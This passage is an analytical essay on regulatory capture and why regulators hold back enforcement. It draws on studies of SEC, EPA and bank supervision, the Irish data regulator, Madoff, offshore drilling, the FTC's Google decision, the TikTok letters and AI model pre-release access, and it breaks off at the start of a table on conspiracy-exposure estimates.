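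Lobbying may well have influenced the EU's decision. Large technology companies wanted simpler rules and more time, and so did many small European firms and several governments. If industry pressure turned the legislature away from the public interest, that would be evidence of capture in lawmaking, which researchers could look for in the drafts, position papers and votes. An assessment of the AI Office's record should exclude the high-risk rules and cover only duties already in force, such as those on developers of general-purpose models.

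## How industry influence leads regulators to hold back

A company that wants less enforcement seldom needs a deal over a particular case. It can spend years influencing the officials who choose the cases, often quite openly, until holding back seems sensible or safe to them. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the closing chapter of a 2014 book on regulatory capture, Moss and Carpenter suspect that influence is rarely bought outright in the United States and that implicit exchanges are much more typical. They add that an industry may not need even implicit exchanges if officials have come to share its view of the world.

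An implicit exchange can come close to a hidden agreement. If a company lets an official know that a job is waiting for her and she acts on that, the two have an understanding, even if neither ever mentions the enforcement case. An official's private hope of a job is not a hidden agreement.

### Influence without a deal

Lobbying is the most familiar channel, and most of it consists of supplying arguments and information. The number of lobbyists working on AI issues in the United States rose by 120% in 2023, and industry had hired 85% of them, according to figures cited in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell et al., 2024). An official who hears a company's case a dozen times and the opposing case once may conclude, sometimes correctly, that the company is right. Public records miss much of this contact. *Lawyers as Lobbyists* (Libgober and Carpenter) shows that exceptions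 in US disclosure law let many powerful advocates describe their work on regulators as legal work and leave it unreported.

The prospect of a job in the industry may also affect how strictly officials regulate it. Wei and colleagues describe a top aide to Senate leader Chuck Schumer who became a policy executive at Microsoft, and Cédric O, a former French minister who joined the AI company Mistral and lobbied for an exemption in the AI Act that would have helped the company. Both had worked on policy, not enforcement. Enforcement lawyers might be more lenient if they hope for a private-sector job, or they might be tougher, since a private law firm may prefer to hire someone who has won difficult cases.

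McCarty's argument that officials who cannot check a company's information end up close to its position applies strongly to AI. In nine of Wei and colleagues' 17 interviews with AI policy experts, the experts named control of information as a channel of influence. One example was that OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. In *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, Philip Wallach questions McCarty's assumption that companies fully understand the social costs of what they do. AI developers often cannot predict how their own models will behave, so a regulator may lack information that the company also lacks.

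Cultural capture can also happen without a deal. In Wallach's account, the law professor James Kwak says it happens when officials identify with the people they regulate, defer to high-status executives, or want to avoid conflict with people they meet face to face. Kwak warns that investigators who look only for traded favors will miss this influence. In seven of Wei and colleagues' interviews, experts raised the influence of status, for example when politicians want to be seen with a fashionable chief executive. None of the experts suggested that regulators identify with the AI industry in the way Kwak describes for finance.

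Finally, officials may hold back simply to avoid complaints, which the economist Clare Leaver called "minimal squawk" behavior in a 2009 paper. In her model, a public-spirited official worries about looking incompetent. If she is too harsh on a company, it will complain loudly and expose her mistake, whereas the people harmed by leniency are scattered and may never notice. She therefore leans toward leniency, although the company has offered her nothing. Leaver tested this on US state commissions that regulate electricity prices. She expected commissioners with longer terms to worry less about their reputations, and found that longer terms were associated with more frequent price reviews and lower household bills.

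The same reasoning applies to AI enforcement. A developer under investigation can complain to ministers and the press, while nobody outside the company may know that it skipped part of a risk assessment. Watchdog groups change this balance by complaining about inaction. Minimal squawk is also hard to classify. If a company makes trouble to deter the next case, it is trying to turn regulation in its favor, which is part of capture. If officials merely expect trouble, the case is closer to Gary's silence about US Steel and better classed as an agenda choice.

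### Why the company's gain proves little

George Stigler, the Chicago economist whose 1971 essay made regulatory capture a central idea in economics, wrote in 1975 that "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects." On this simple rule, a researcher looking for capture should infer a regulation's purpose from who gains by it and ignore its announced purpose.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reject inferring capture from the fact that an industry benefits from a policy. They credit the economist Roger Noll with the objection that almost any public policy makes somebody better off. An industry can also gain because officials made a mistake, an agency drifted from its original purpose, or a good policy happened to suit it.

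In 1927, the US decided not to open more radio frequencies to broadcasters. Later writers treated this as a classic case of capture because existing stations gained from the lack of competition. But when Moss and Jonathan Decker examined the record, they found that every major interest group had supported the decision, including listeners, who did not want their radios to become obsolete. Wallach notes that broadcasters were split, and that some of them were the strongest supporters of expansion.

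Stigler's rule works especially badly for non-enforcement. A company always gains when a regulator leaves it alone, even if the complaint against it was baseless. The gain is equally certain under all five explanations, so it cannot help an observer choose between them.

Carpenter and Moss also warn against treating motives and predictions as evidence. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to try to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first US federal regulatory agency, because it would come to take "the business and railroad view of things." Scholars have long quoted the letter as proof that the railroads captured the agency, but it shows only that a lawyer with a stake in the matter expected this to happen.

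### The three-part test

In place of Stigler's rule, Carpenter and Moss set three requirements for a claim of capture.

The first is a "defeasible" account of the public interest, meaning one that others could show to be wrong. Carpenter and Moss do not insist on a particular measure, and mention both the repeated choices of democratic majorities and welfare-economics calculations. For enforcement, the easiest benchmark is usually the statute. An observer might say that the law requires a regulator to investigate any serious incident, and a critic could answer by pointing to a clause that lets the regulator decide whether to investigate.

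The researcher must then show that policy moved away from that benchmark and toward the industry. Carpenter and Moss count weaker enforcement as a form of capture and call it "corrosive," in contrast to the older pattern in which established companies used regulation to keep out competitors. They think deregulation through elections and legislation is less likely to count as capture than deregulation that an agency starts on its own. The federal cases that the Trump administration dropped don't fit neatly into either category, because an elected president changed the priorities but Congress did not change the laws.

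The last requirement is evidence that the industry intentionally tried to bring about the shift, and that its actions plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. A motive is not enough. This requirement is the hardest to meet, because companies rarely document their attempts to influence a regulator against the public interest, and researchers cannot observe what the regulator would have done without the lobbying.

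Carpenter and Moss admit that requiring proof of intent may lead them to miss real capture. They accept this risk because they think observers now claim capture far too often. The risk is considerable, because they call proof of how far capture went "elusive" even in the closest American case they can find, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes and fares until Congress abolished it. Wallach takes this to mean that probably no case meets their definition without controversy. Kwak accepts that cultural capture may not meet their definition either.

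So the test is a good standard for asserting capture but not for ruling it out. In the worked example of the dropped case, capture was the most probable explanation, at 42%, although the observer had no evidence of the company's intent. She could reasonably say that capture was her leading explanation, but not that she had established it.

Wallach also objects that calling an agency captured lets critics dismiss anyone who defends its policy as a tool of the industry, without explaining why the policy is bad. He adds that researchers can mistake persuasion for capture, since the data look the same when business wins an argument on its merits. In the United States, mine safety enforcement tends to tighten after a deadly accident and relax later, which critics blame on capture. Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer argue that the pattern also depends on which party holds the presidency, so some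 of the leniency comes from voters electing a government friendly to business.

### Do connected companies face less enforcement?

Because proof of intent is rare, most researchers look for statistical patterns instead, often in SEC enforcement. *Political connections and SEC enforcement* (Correia, 2014) examined companies and executives with long-term political ties through campaign contributions and lobbying. Connected companies were less likely to face SEC enforcement, and paid lower penalties when they did.

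Contributions reduced enforcement more when they went to politicians well placed to pressure the SEC. This makes it harder to attribute the result to politically connected companies keeping better accounts, because better accounts should help a company whichever politicians it supports.

Heese, Khan and Ramanna (2017), in *Is the SEC captured?*, found the opposite pattern at an earlier stage of oversight. The SEC routinely reviews companies' annual reports and sends a comment letter if it has questions. It sent one to between 20% and 40% of listed companies in each year from 2005 to 2012, a much larger sample than enforcement cases provide. Heese and colleagues matched political donors with non-donors by year, by the SEC office that reviewed them, and by characteristics such as the complexity of their accounts. Donors had a 38.5% chance of receiving a letter, compared with 33.7% for matched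 non-donors.

The SEC also reviewed connected companies more thoroughly, covering more topics, going through more rounds of correspondence and more often involving a supervisor. Companies that had lobbied the SEC directly, or were top donors to the legislators who oversee it, were more likely to receive a letter. If influence made the SEC generally lax toward connected companies, they should have received fewer letters and easier questions.

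Heese and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that SEC staff treat political ties as a warning sign and get problems fixed early, which leaves fewer cases for the enforcement division. They also consider whether only the enforcement side is captured, since the SEC's politically appointed commissioners vote on enforcement cases but have no direct influence over comment letters. They object that this would not explain why connected companies receive extra letters. That is true, but the two explanations are compatible, because staff could be more suspicious of connected companies while commissioners are more reluctant to punish them.

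Evidence from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) fits that combination better than it fits early correction. In *Corporate Political Connections and Favorable Environmental Regulation*, Heitz, Wang and Wang used close elections to compare companies with and without political connections. Whether a company's candidate wins a close race is largely luck, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. Both groups released similar amounts of regulated pollutants, and the EPA investigated them equally often, but the connected companies faced less enforcement and lower penalties. If they had been fixing their problems early, their emissions should have been lower.

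In both agencies, influence seems to matter late in the process, between the investigation and the penalty. The EU AI Office's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic are evidence against a secret promise, but much weaker evidence against capture, because a captured regulator might ask many questions and still impose no penalty.

### How much inaction lobbying could explain

In *Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions*, a Cato Institute summary of his research, the economist Thomas Lambert estimates that lobbying reduced a US bank's chance of a severe enforcement action by 44.7%, and that each additional year of lobbying experience reduced it by 11.4%. His data cover commercial and savings banks during the financial crisis and its aftermath, when regulators were unusually active.

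Lambert then tried to separate two explanations. If lobbying gave regulators useful information, the banks they spared should have been sound. But lobbying might instead have won those banks special treatment, known as regulatory capture, which would have let them be reckless. The lobbying banks had a 12% higher risk of default and an almost 50% lower return on assets than other banks. Lambert concludes that capture fits better, although he cannot rule out that information played some part.

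If weak banks lobby more because they are in trouble, the estimate would, if anything, understate the effect of lobbying, since troubled banks should attract more enforcement.

Lobbying can reduce the chance of a severe action by 44.7% and still explain a much smaller share of inaction. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of a severe action if it does not lobby, and therefore a 5.5% chance if it does. Out of 1,000 lobbying banks, about 945 will face no severe action, but 900 would have faced none anyway. Lobbying accounts for the other 45, or about 5% of the inaction. The next table applies the same reduction to different starting probabilities.

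| Chance of action without lobbying | Chance of action with lobbying | Share of inaction that lobbying explains |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 5.5% | 4.7% |
| 50% | 27.7% | 31% |
| 90% | 49.8% | 80% |

Where enforcement would be rare anyway, influence explains almost none of the inaction, but the same amount of influence explains most of it where enforcement would otherwise be nearly certain. The table assumes that Lambert's estimate is causal, and nobody knows whether the figure for banks applies to AI developers, but the pattern holds for any fixed percentage reduction in the chance of enforcement. Influence is therefore a much better explanation when a regulator ignores a flagrant, well-documented breach than when it ignores an ordinary complaint.

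### Two supervisors for the same bank

It is usually difficult to tell whether a regulator is too lenient or just supervises better-behaved companies. US banking law helps because federal and state supervisors take turns examining the same state-chartered banks at fixed intervals. A bank cannot choose its examiner, so any consistent difference between its federal and state ratings should come from the supervisors.

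Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, used this rotation to compare federal and state supervisors. Federal supervisors lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often, and state supervisors partly reversed these downgrades by raising ratings more often. Banks that state supervisors had treated relatively leniently were more likely to end up in severe distress.

This is strong evidence that some regulators hold back more than others under identical rules. The reason is less clear, and the economists' account of it changed. In the 2012 version, Agarwal and colleagues wrote that capture by the industry and the characteristics of supervisory staff could explain some of the differences between states. A year later, they traced the leniency to concern for the local economy and to differences in staff and money. They found no support for corruption, which they defined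 to include officials going easy on banks in the hope of a job.

Concern for the local economy is an agenda choice unless the banks created or exploited it, but it can look like capture to outsiders because a supervisor who protects local jobs also protects the bank. The rotation gives researchers a good benchmark and a measurable departure from it, which covers most of the first two parts of Carpenter and Moss's test, but it provides no evidence of the industry's intent.

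### Lawyers who leave for private firms

*Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) considers two ways the revolving door, the movement of staff between regulators and industry, might affect the SEC's trial lawyers. Lawyers who want private jobs might pursue cases harder to show off their skill, or they might go easy on defendants to please future employers. The study tracked the careers of 336 lawyers across 284 civil cases over misleading accounts from 1990 to 2007. It assessed how aggressive each case was using measures such as the damages collected as a share of investors' losses and whether the SEC named the chief executive as a defendant.

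*Revolving Door and SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, the later journal version, reports overall results that favored the first prediction and some evidence for the second. An official's later move to a company's law firm is therefore not enough to show that the official had been lenient.

The study covers only cases that reached litigation, so it cannot show what happened to cases the SEC never brought. Michael Smallberg, an investigator at a watchdog group, raised this objection in the New York Times article *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*. He had found contacts between current and former SEC employees long before an investigation reached litigation. A lawyer could fight hard in public after someone else had quietly closed a case that looked weaker. In *Revolving Elites*, Cox and Thomas (2019) judged the research on SEC staff as a whole to be inconclusive.

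### The Irish data regulator

Critics probably accuse Ireland's Data Protection Commission of being captured by industry more often than any other regulator of technology companies. It leads EU privacy cases against Meta, TikTok and other companies with their European headquarters in Ireland, where ten large companies pay more than half of all corporation tax. Its record allows an unusually good test of the accusation, because other European authorities review its draft decisions.

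This review provides the benchmark. If other authorities object to a draft and the disagreement isn't resolved, the EDPB settles it by vote. The board can be wrong, and companies can challenge the results in court, but neither the companies nor their critics control the board.

By that standard, the Irish regulator was too lenient in its early cases. The board had settled seven disputes over the regulator's draft decisions by the end of May 2023. In at least five of them, the final fine was well above what the regulator had proposed.

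| Case | Fine in the Irish draft | Final fine |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter, data breach (2020) | €135,000–275,000 | €450,000 |
| WhatsApp, transparency (2021) | €30–50 million | €225 million |
| Facebook, personalized advertising (2023) | €28–36 million | €210 million |
| Instagram, personalized advertising (2023) | €18–23 million | €180 million |
| Meta, data transfers to the United States (2023) | None | €1.2 billion |

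The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, calculated in May 2023 that the other authorities had overruled 75% of the Irish regulator's decisions in EU cases. The number of cases is very small, and six of the seven disputes concerned Meta. The review may also be biased, since authorities probably object to low fines more readily than to high ones. Even so, random mistakes would not have been so large and so often in the same direction.

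Evidence of the industry's role is thinner. In 2020 noyb alleged that Facebook and the regulator had held ten confidential meetings before the GDPR took effect, about the legal basis on which Facebook would process users' data. In its drafts on advertising, the regulator later accepted Meta's argument that the company could rely on its contract with users and did not need their consent. The board rejected that argument and told the regulator to investigate further. The regulator sued the board over this instruction and lost in January 2025.

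The agreement followed the meetings, which is suspicious but does not show that the meetings caused it, so the third part of the test remains unproved. Regulators often meet companies before a new law takes effect. The officials may have sincerely accepted the contract argument, whether from honest legal judgment or cultural capture. They also have to defend their fines in the Irish courts, which gives them a reason to propose cautious ones.

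Later cases look different. Between September 2024 and May 2025 the regulator fined Meta €91 million and €251 million, LinkedIn €310 million and TikTok €530 million. The other authorities raised no objections to any of the four draft decisions. In August 2024 the regulator also took the social network X to court over the use of Europeans' posts to train the AI model Grok, and within days X agreed to stop.

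The change could mean that outside pressure corrected industry influence, or that honest officials learned what the board expected. It does not fit well with a standing promise to protect the technology companies, which the regulator could hardly have kept anyway because the board could compel it to act. But the delays persisted, and the LinkedIn case began with a complaint made in 2018. If industry influence works through delay, large fines at the end of a case do not rule it out.

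In September 2025 the Irish government chose Niamh Sweeney, a former Meta lobbyist, as one of the regulator's commissioners, and noyb and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties both objected. The appointment creates an opportunity for cultural capture, but it cannot explain the lenient drafts, which came years earlier. It would be evidence about later decisions only if the regulator's treatment of Meta changed compared with its treatment of similar companies.

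### What studies of the AI industry have counted

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. They did not approach anyone then affiliated with a developer of general-purpose AI. Experts named agenda-setting as a channel of influence in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13 and industry influence over academic research in 10. Most were worried about weak regulation or none at all, and few thought companies were using regulation to keep out competitors.

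Most of the experts did not think that industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI. They also disagreed about what the policy should achieve, and named 14 goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, and no other goal in more than seven. This disagreement makes the first part of Carpenter and Moss's test difficult to apply to AI policy as a whole. That part is easier to apply to enforcement once a legislature has passed a statute.

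The experts said little about enforcement, probably because no government was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI. One warned that lax enforcement against technology companies could happen again, citing Facebook, which had let advertisers target housing ads by race. The expert said that regulators had failed to act for years because they "didn't understand what was happening" and lacked the capacity to apply old rules to new systems. The expert thus attributed the inaction to limited resources, although the interview was about regulatory capture.

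Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, made the first attempt to count signs of capture in AI. They defined 27 mechanisms, from lobbying and bribery to "hyping technologies," and looked for them in 100 news articles. Researchers had shared 25 of the articles in a private discussion group. The other 75 were Reuters reports on AI regulation from three periods between late 2023 and early 2025, around the negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the global AI summits. They found 249 instances of these mechanisms, and only 11 articles, all from Reuters, contained none.

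The results depended heavily on how the articles were chosen. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles shared by researchers and 3% of the Reuters reports, and the revolving door appeared in 24% and 5%, respectively. The shared articles came from people already interested in capture, so the Reuters figures are a better guide to ordinary news coverage. Even those figures depend on what journalists find newsworthy, and they leave out lobbying that nobody reports.

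The labels also required a lot of judgment. Two people read each article separately and chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100. For 35, they had no mechanism in common. They then discussed every disagreement and dropped any label they could not agree on. This probably removed some simple mistakes, but another team using the same definitions could get a very different total.

Many of the 249 instances would not count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's test. Among the most common were companies disregarding existing laws (17%) and misinterpreting them (14%). Breaking the law does not in itself influence the regulator. Whether capture has occurred depends on whether the regulator brings a case, and why. Birhane and colleagues describe the instances as fitting patterns of capture, but say that they do not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it.

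Neither study can therefore show how often capture causes non-enforcement. Wei and colleagues collected opinions about channels of influence before there was any enforcement to study. Birhane and colleagues counted mentions of those channels in the news, but did not record how often a regulator held back or would have acted without industry influence. Estimating this would require a list of suspected violations that regulators knew about, including those the press never reported, and a record of how regulators less exposed to industry handled similar ones. Lambert could approximate this for banks because federal agencies had supervised thousands of them for decades. Nobody can yet do the same for AI because there are few companies and the laws are new.

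## What investigations later found behind inaction

Lambert could estimate how much lobbying reduces enforcement on average, but an average cannot show why a regulator left a particular company alone. The regulator's files sometimes contain the reason. In four American cases where outsiders suspected favoritism, an inspector general, a leak or a records request later revealed some of what was in the files.

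### Madoff and the examiners who did not check his trades

In December 2008, the New York financier Bernard Madoff confessed that his investment business was a Ponzi scheme, in which he paid earlier clients with later clients' money. The SEC had received complaints about him since 1992 but had never charged him with fraud. It was easy to suspect that somebody had protected him, because he was a former chairman of Nasdaq and an SEC official who had worked on an examination of his firm later married his niece.

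The SEC's inspector general, an internal watchdog who could question staff and read their emails, investigated the agency's failure to uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme. His 477-page public report (SEC Office of Inspector General, 2009) found no evidence that an improper connection to the Madoff family had influenced the staff who examined or investigated the firm. It did find that the SEC had received "more than ample information" to justify a thorough inquiry. beSpacific's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* reproduces part of the report's summary.

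The SEC received six substantial complaints about Madoff and conducted three examinations and two investigations of his business. Most of the staff had little experience with Ponzi schemes. They caught him in contradictions, accepted his explanations, and never checked with an outside party that his trades had taken place. The clearing house that should have held his clients' shares could have told them that he had only a tiny fraction of what he claimed.

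Resource limits fit this case best, though examiners lacked skill more than time. The five inquiries took a good deal of time, and more examiners with the same training might have missed the fraud again. There was also some deference to Madoff, which he could benefit from without asking for anything. A senior official reminded junior examiners that he was well connected and powerful, which resembles the fear of complaints in Leaver's model.

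The more likely investigators were to find any deal that existed, the more a clean report should reduce suspicion. The observer in the dropped-case example had put the probability of a hidden agreement at 14%. If the investigators had a 60% chance of finding such an agreement and found none, she should lower her estimate to about 6%. A journalist without access to the emails would probably have missed a deal, so the same finding from him should lower her estimate much less.

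### Gifts and thin supervision on the oil rigs

On 20 April 2010, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and causing an enormous oil spill. The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Interior Department, inspected offshore rigs and collected the government's oil royalties. Its staff already had a reputation for partying with the industry, and many people concluded that oil companies had bought their way out of supervision.

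The reputation came largely from the Interior Department's Office of Inspector General's *Investigative Report of MMS Oil Marketing Group* (2008). The report covers a Colorado program that took royalties as oil and gas and resold them. Between 2002 and 2006, 19 employees, about a third of the program's staff, accepted gifts from companies they did business with. Two of them did so at least 135 times. Some employees used cocaine, and two had sexual relationships with company representatives.

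Industry representatives denied getting anything in return, though five Chevron employees refused interviews. Representatives of one major oil company said that Energy Department officials, who dealt with the same industry, routinely turned down meals and gifts, so the culture at MMS was not an unavoidable result of working with oil companies. But the program sold oil and did not inspect rigs, so the scandal was weak evidence about drilling safety.

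*Island Operating Company, et. al* (2010), a report by the Interior Department's Office of Inspector General, found that companies had treated inspectors at the MMS office in Lake Charles, Louisiana, to meals, shooting contests and a trip to a college football game. Many inspectors had worked on the same platforms and had known the companies' staff since childhood. One wrote in an email that he took gifts from "good friends that I wouldn't write up anyway," but later denied trading leniency for gifts.

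The investigators also checked the record of an inspector who had negotiated a job with the Island Operating Company, which ran platforms for their owners. Between October 2007 and May 2008, he carried out 47 inspections of its platforms and recorded 16 violations. After the job talks began in June, he carried out four more inspections and recorded no violations. He joined the company in August.

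The numbers are small, though this looks damning. If no inspection found more than one violation, 31 of the first 47 were clean, and at that rate the chance of four clean inspections in a row was (31/47)^4, or about 19%. If some found several, more of the 47 were clean and the chance was higher. Federal prosecutors declined the case.

Don Howard, a regional supervisor in New Orleans, came closest to trading official action for gifts. He accepted hunting and fishing trips and other gifts worth about $6,700 from the drilling contractor Rowan. Apparently at Rowan's request, he improperly issued a letter directing the company to salvage a sunken rig, which appeared to be important to its $90 million insurance claim. MMS fired him in January 2007, and he pleaded guilty to making a false statement about the gifts. Gift-taking in the region then fell sharply. Howard did one company a favor, which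 is different from promising to ignore its violations.

Investigators also found plenty of ordinary weakness. *A New Horizon* (2010), an evaluation by the Interior Department's Office of Inspector General after the disaster, allows a comparison between two regions of the same agency.

| | Gulf of Mexico | Pacific |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | 55 | 5 |
| Facilities | More than 3,000 | 23 |
| Facilities per inspector | About 55 | About 5 |
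| Share of inspections without notice | Under 3% | 92% |

Some Gulf operators stopped work until the inspector left, to avoid a violation. Coast Guard security rules required advance notice at certain facilities, and a 2007 MMS policy referred to special notification arrangements with certain companies. Such arrangements help the companies, but the agency had put them in an official document.

The engineers who approved changes to wells were also overloaded. In the New Orleans district, applications rose 71% between 2005 and 2009 while staffing barely changed, and operators pressed for faster answers. Engineers let some operators test their blind shear rams, the blades that cut the drill pipe and seal a runaway well, every 14 days instead of seven. The evaluators could not tell whether these exceptions were necessary.

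Regulatory capture and limited resources both fit the evidence on the offshore regulator. The gifts and friendships are good evidence of cultural capture, and a company-paid trip comes closer than most evidence to showing the intent that Carpenter and Moss's three-part test requires. A shortage of inspectors explains much of the thin supervision. A standing promise of leniency fits the evidence less well, since platform owners who used Island Operating paid $572,500 in fines between 2004 and 2009. The gifts do not explain the Deepwater Horizon disaster, because most of them dated from before 2007 and a different district office supervised the well.

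### The FTC's decision not to sue Google

Wolters Kluwer's *Revisiting FTC's 2013 Google Decision* notes that the FTC closed its investigation of Google's search business in January 2013 with a public statement of only four pages. Two years later, while answering a records request, the agency accidentally released every other page of an internal memo. Edelman's *Beyond the FTC Memorandum* describes the complete document as a 169-page analysis by the staff of the Bureau of Competition, dated August 2012. The staff were more critical of Google than the commissioners had been. The Wall Street Journal then reported on Google's close ties to the White House and on meetings during the investigation.

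The commissioners objected strongly in a public statement. The FTC (2015) said that all five, three Democrats and two Republicans, had found "no legal basis" for a case over search, the main focus of the investigation. It added that the agency's lawyers and economists had also recommended against one, and that the newspaper had offered no fact to show that the meetings mattered. The FTC also said that some staff attorneys had "raised concerns" about other practices, and that Google had made commitments on some of these.

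In 2021 Politico published 312 pages of FTC documents, including the economists' memos. They largely support the agency's account of search. *The FTC Did Not ‘Fumble the Future’ in Its Google Search Investigation* (Manne and Auer, 2021) reports that even the lawyers thought a case over Google favoring its own services in search results had little chance in court. Google's *The 2012 FTC staff papers* also stresses that every part of the agency that reviewed the design of Google's search engine recommended against suing.

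But "raised concerns" understated the disagreement over the contracts that made Google the exclusive search provider on phones from Apple and the major carriers. The lawyers had urged the commissioners to sue over these contracts. The commissioners refused because, according to EPIC's *Records Show FTC Botched Google Antitrust Investigation* (2021), they thought mobile search was only a small part of the market, a view that soon became outdated.

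The economists had advised against suing. One of them, Ken Heyer, wrote that he saw no appropriate, effective remedy that would be cheap to police, but that reasonable people might disagree. Luu, an engineer who compared the two sides' memos, found the lawyers' case defensible and the economists' memo full of major errors. Manne and Auer reply that the lawyers also made bad predictions, and that uncertainty about a fast-changing market is a reason not to intervene.

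The Justice Department sued Google in 2020 over similar contracts and later won. The ruling vindicates the lawyers' theory, at least on the later facts, but it cannot show what the commissioners believed in 2012, before most searches had moved to phones.

Legal uncertainty fits the FTC's decision best, if it includes Heyer's doubts about what a victory could achieve. The memos are good evidence because staff wrote them before the decision and did not expect the public to read them. But they cannot show the commissioners' private reasons for departing from the lawyers' advice on the phone contracts, and industry influence could have played a part. A secret promise, however, would have had to secure at least three of the five votes while Microsoft, Amazon and other powerful companies were lobbying for action against Google.

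The partial release in 2015 also misled people, because readers who had half of the lawyers' memo and none of the economists' could easily think that the commissioners had overruled a united staff. An observer would have been right to become more suspicious in 2015 and less suspicious in 2021.

### The TikTok letters

In the TikTok case, the records did contain a promise not to enforce the law. A 2024 statute barred app stores and hosting companies from supporting TikTok after 19 January 2025 unless its Chinese owner sold it. Companies that broke the law risked fines of up to $5,000 per user, which could have cost Apple and Google many billions of dollars.

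On 20 January, Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. He also told the attorney general to write to each provider that it had not broken the law and faced no liability, according to MuckRock's *Attorney General Letters Implementing Executive Order 14166*, a public request for the letters. Apple and Google still kept TikTok out of their stores until 13 February. Engadget's *Here are the letters* recounts news reports from the time that the two companies had received assurances from the department.

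The text came out that July after requests under the US Freedom of Information Act. A Google shareholder had sued for it, according to heise's *US TikTok ban*. ABA Journal's *AG Bondi cited this justification for Trump's power to ignore TikTok ban* reports that Attorney General Pam Bondi had told companies the Justice Department was "irrevocably relinquishing" claims against them. The department also promised to oppose lawsuits by others.

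According to Rozenshtein's *Justice Department Releases Letters Concerning PAFACAA Enforcement* (2025), Bondi reasoned that a sudden shutdown of TikTok would interfere with the president's constitutional duties on national security and foreign affairs. In *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok* (2025), Rozenshtein calls this a radical theory that would let presidents set aside Congress's foreign affairs powers whenever they found them inconvenient.

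The letters meet most of the definition of a hidden agreement, because officials communicated a commitment and the companies acted on it. But the president had publicly announced the policy and ordered the letters, and newspapers had reported on them, so only the exact terms and legal reasoning were secret. The case is best classed as an open agenda choice with some hidden terms.

The companies' behavior also suggests that a secret oral promise would have been worth little to them. A later administration could sue over the same conduct, so they waited for a written assurance they could produce in court. Companies that risk huge liability have a strong reason to get such promises in writing, and a written promise can later become public.

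### Access to AI models before release

In June 2026, a US executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most capable AI models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October 2026, argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

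All of this is public, but the details of how the framework works are not. In early November, officials were refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot check whether developers receive anything in return for access.

The TikTok letters are a reason to keep asking, because those undisclosed documents did contain a promise of non-enforcement. But officials would have other reasons to keep the AI framework secret. The records could include trade secrets, which FOIA allows agencies to withhold, or test results that would help someone misuse a model. If officials would refuse to release the records 95% of the time with a secret promise and 85% of the time without one, a refusal would raise the probability of a promise only from 2% to 2.2%.

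A developer breaks no rule by declining to join a voluntary framework, so a secret promise not to enforce the rules would have to cover something else, such as export controls or the FTC's consumer protection rules. The government used export controls against Anthropic that same month, which is evidence against a promise to the company covering them.

The framework creates regular private contact between developers and officials, which would make a hidden agreement easier to reach, but it does not show that either side made a commitment. If the documents become public, the important passages will be any that limit how the government may use what it learns or that waive claims against participating developers.

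### Why these cases give no rate

None of the four cases is a clear example of a hidden agreement, but they do not show that such agreements are rare. Even if the cases were a random sample and the investigators had missed nothing, finding none in four would be compatible with a true rate as high as 53%, which would produce that result about 5% of the time (0.47^4).

The investigated cases are also far from a random sample, because inspectors general and journalists opened them after a disaster or a confession, or because a famous company was involved. Suppose regulators drop 1,000 cases, and investigators open the 20 most suspicious and find two secret deals. The rate among the opened cases is 10%. If the other 980 contain no deals, the rate among all 1,000 is 0.2%. But if careful officials make their deals look like routine closures, the 980 could contain dozens.

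In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, Hagen (2022) makes much the same point about secrets in general as Harrington and Wei do about cartels. Hagen takes it from the philosopher David Coady, who notes that nobody can give an example of a secret that has been kept to this day.

A random audit would give a better estimate because it would remove the bias toward scandals. If an inspector general picked 300 closed cases at random, read the files, questioned the staff, and found no secret deals, the true rate would probably be below 1%. The audit would still miss deals that left no trace in the files or testimony.

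### Whether somebody would have talked

People often dismiss suspicions of a secret deal by saying that somebody would have talked by now. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to put numbers on this. The physicist's model starts with p, the chance that any one person in on the secret exposes it in a given year, by accident or on purpose. If N people know, the chance that none of them does so in a year is (1 − p)^N, and the chance that at least one does is 1 minus that. Grimes treats this figure as a constant yearly rate of exposure. The probability that the secret comes out within t years is then:

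P = 1 − exp(−t × (1 − (1 − p)^N))

Here exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.

Grimes's original paper contained an error in cases where N changes. For 5,000 people who gradually die off, one curve rose to 38% after 29 years and then fell, although a secret that has come out cannot become secret again. In a published *Correction* (Grimes, 2016), he replaced the multiplication by t with an integral, which adds up the rate over time as N changes:

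P = 1 − exp(−∫ (1 − (1 − p)^N(t)) dt)

When N is constant, the two formulas are the same, so the first is fine for a small group that stays the same size. Grimes used the corrected form again in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*.

The lowest p that Grimes derived was about 4 in a million per year, and the highest was about 1 in 4,000. The next table applies both values, and an invented value of 1 in 100, to a secret that people keep for five years.

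| People who know | p = 4 in a million | p = 1 in 4,000 | p = 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
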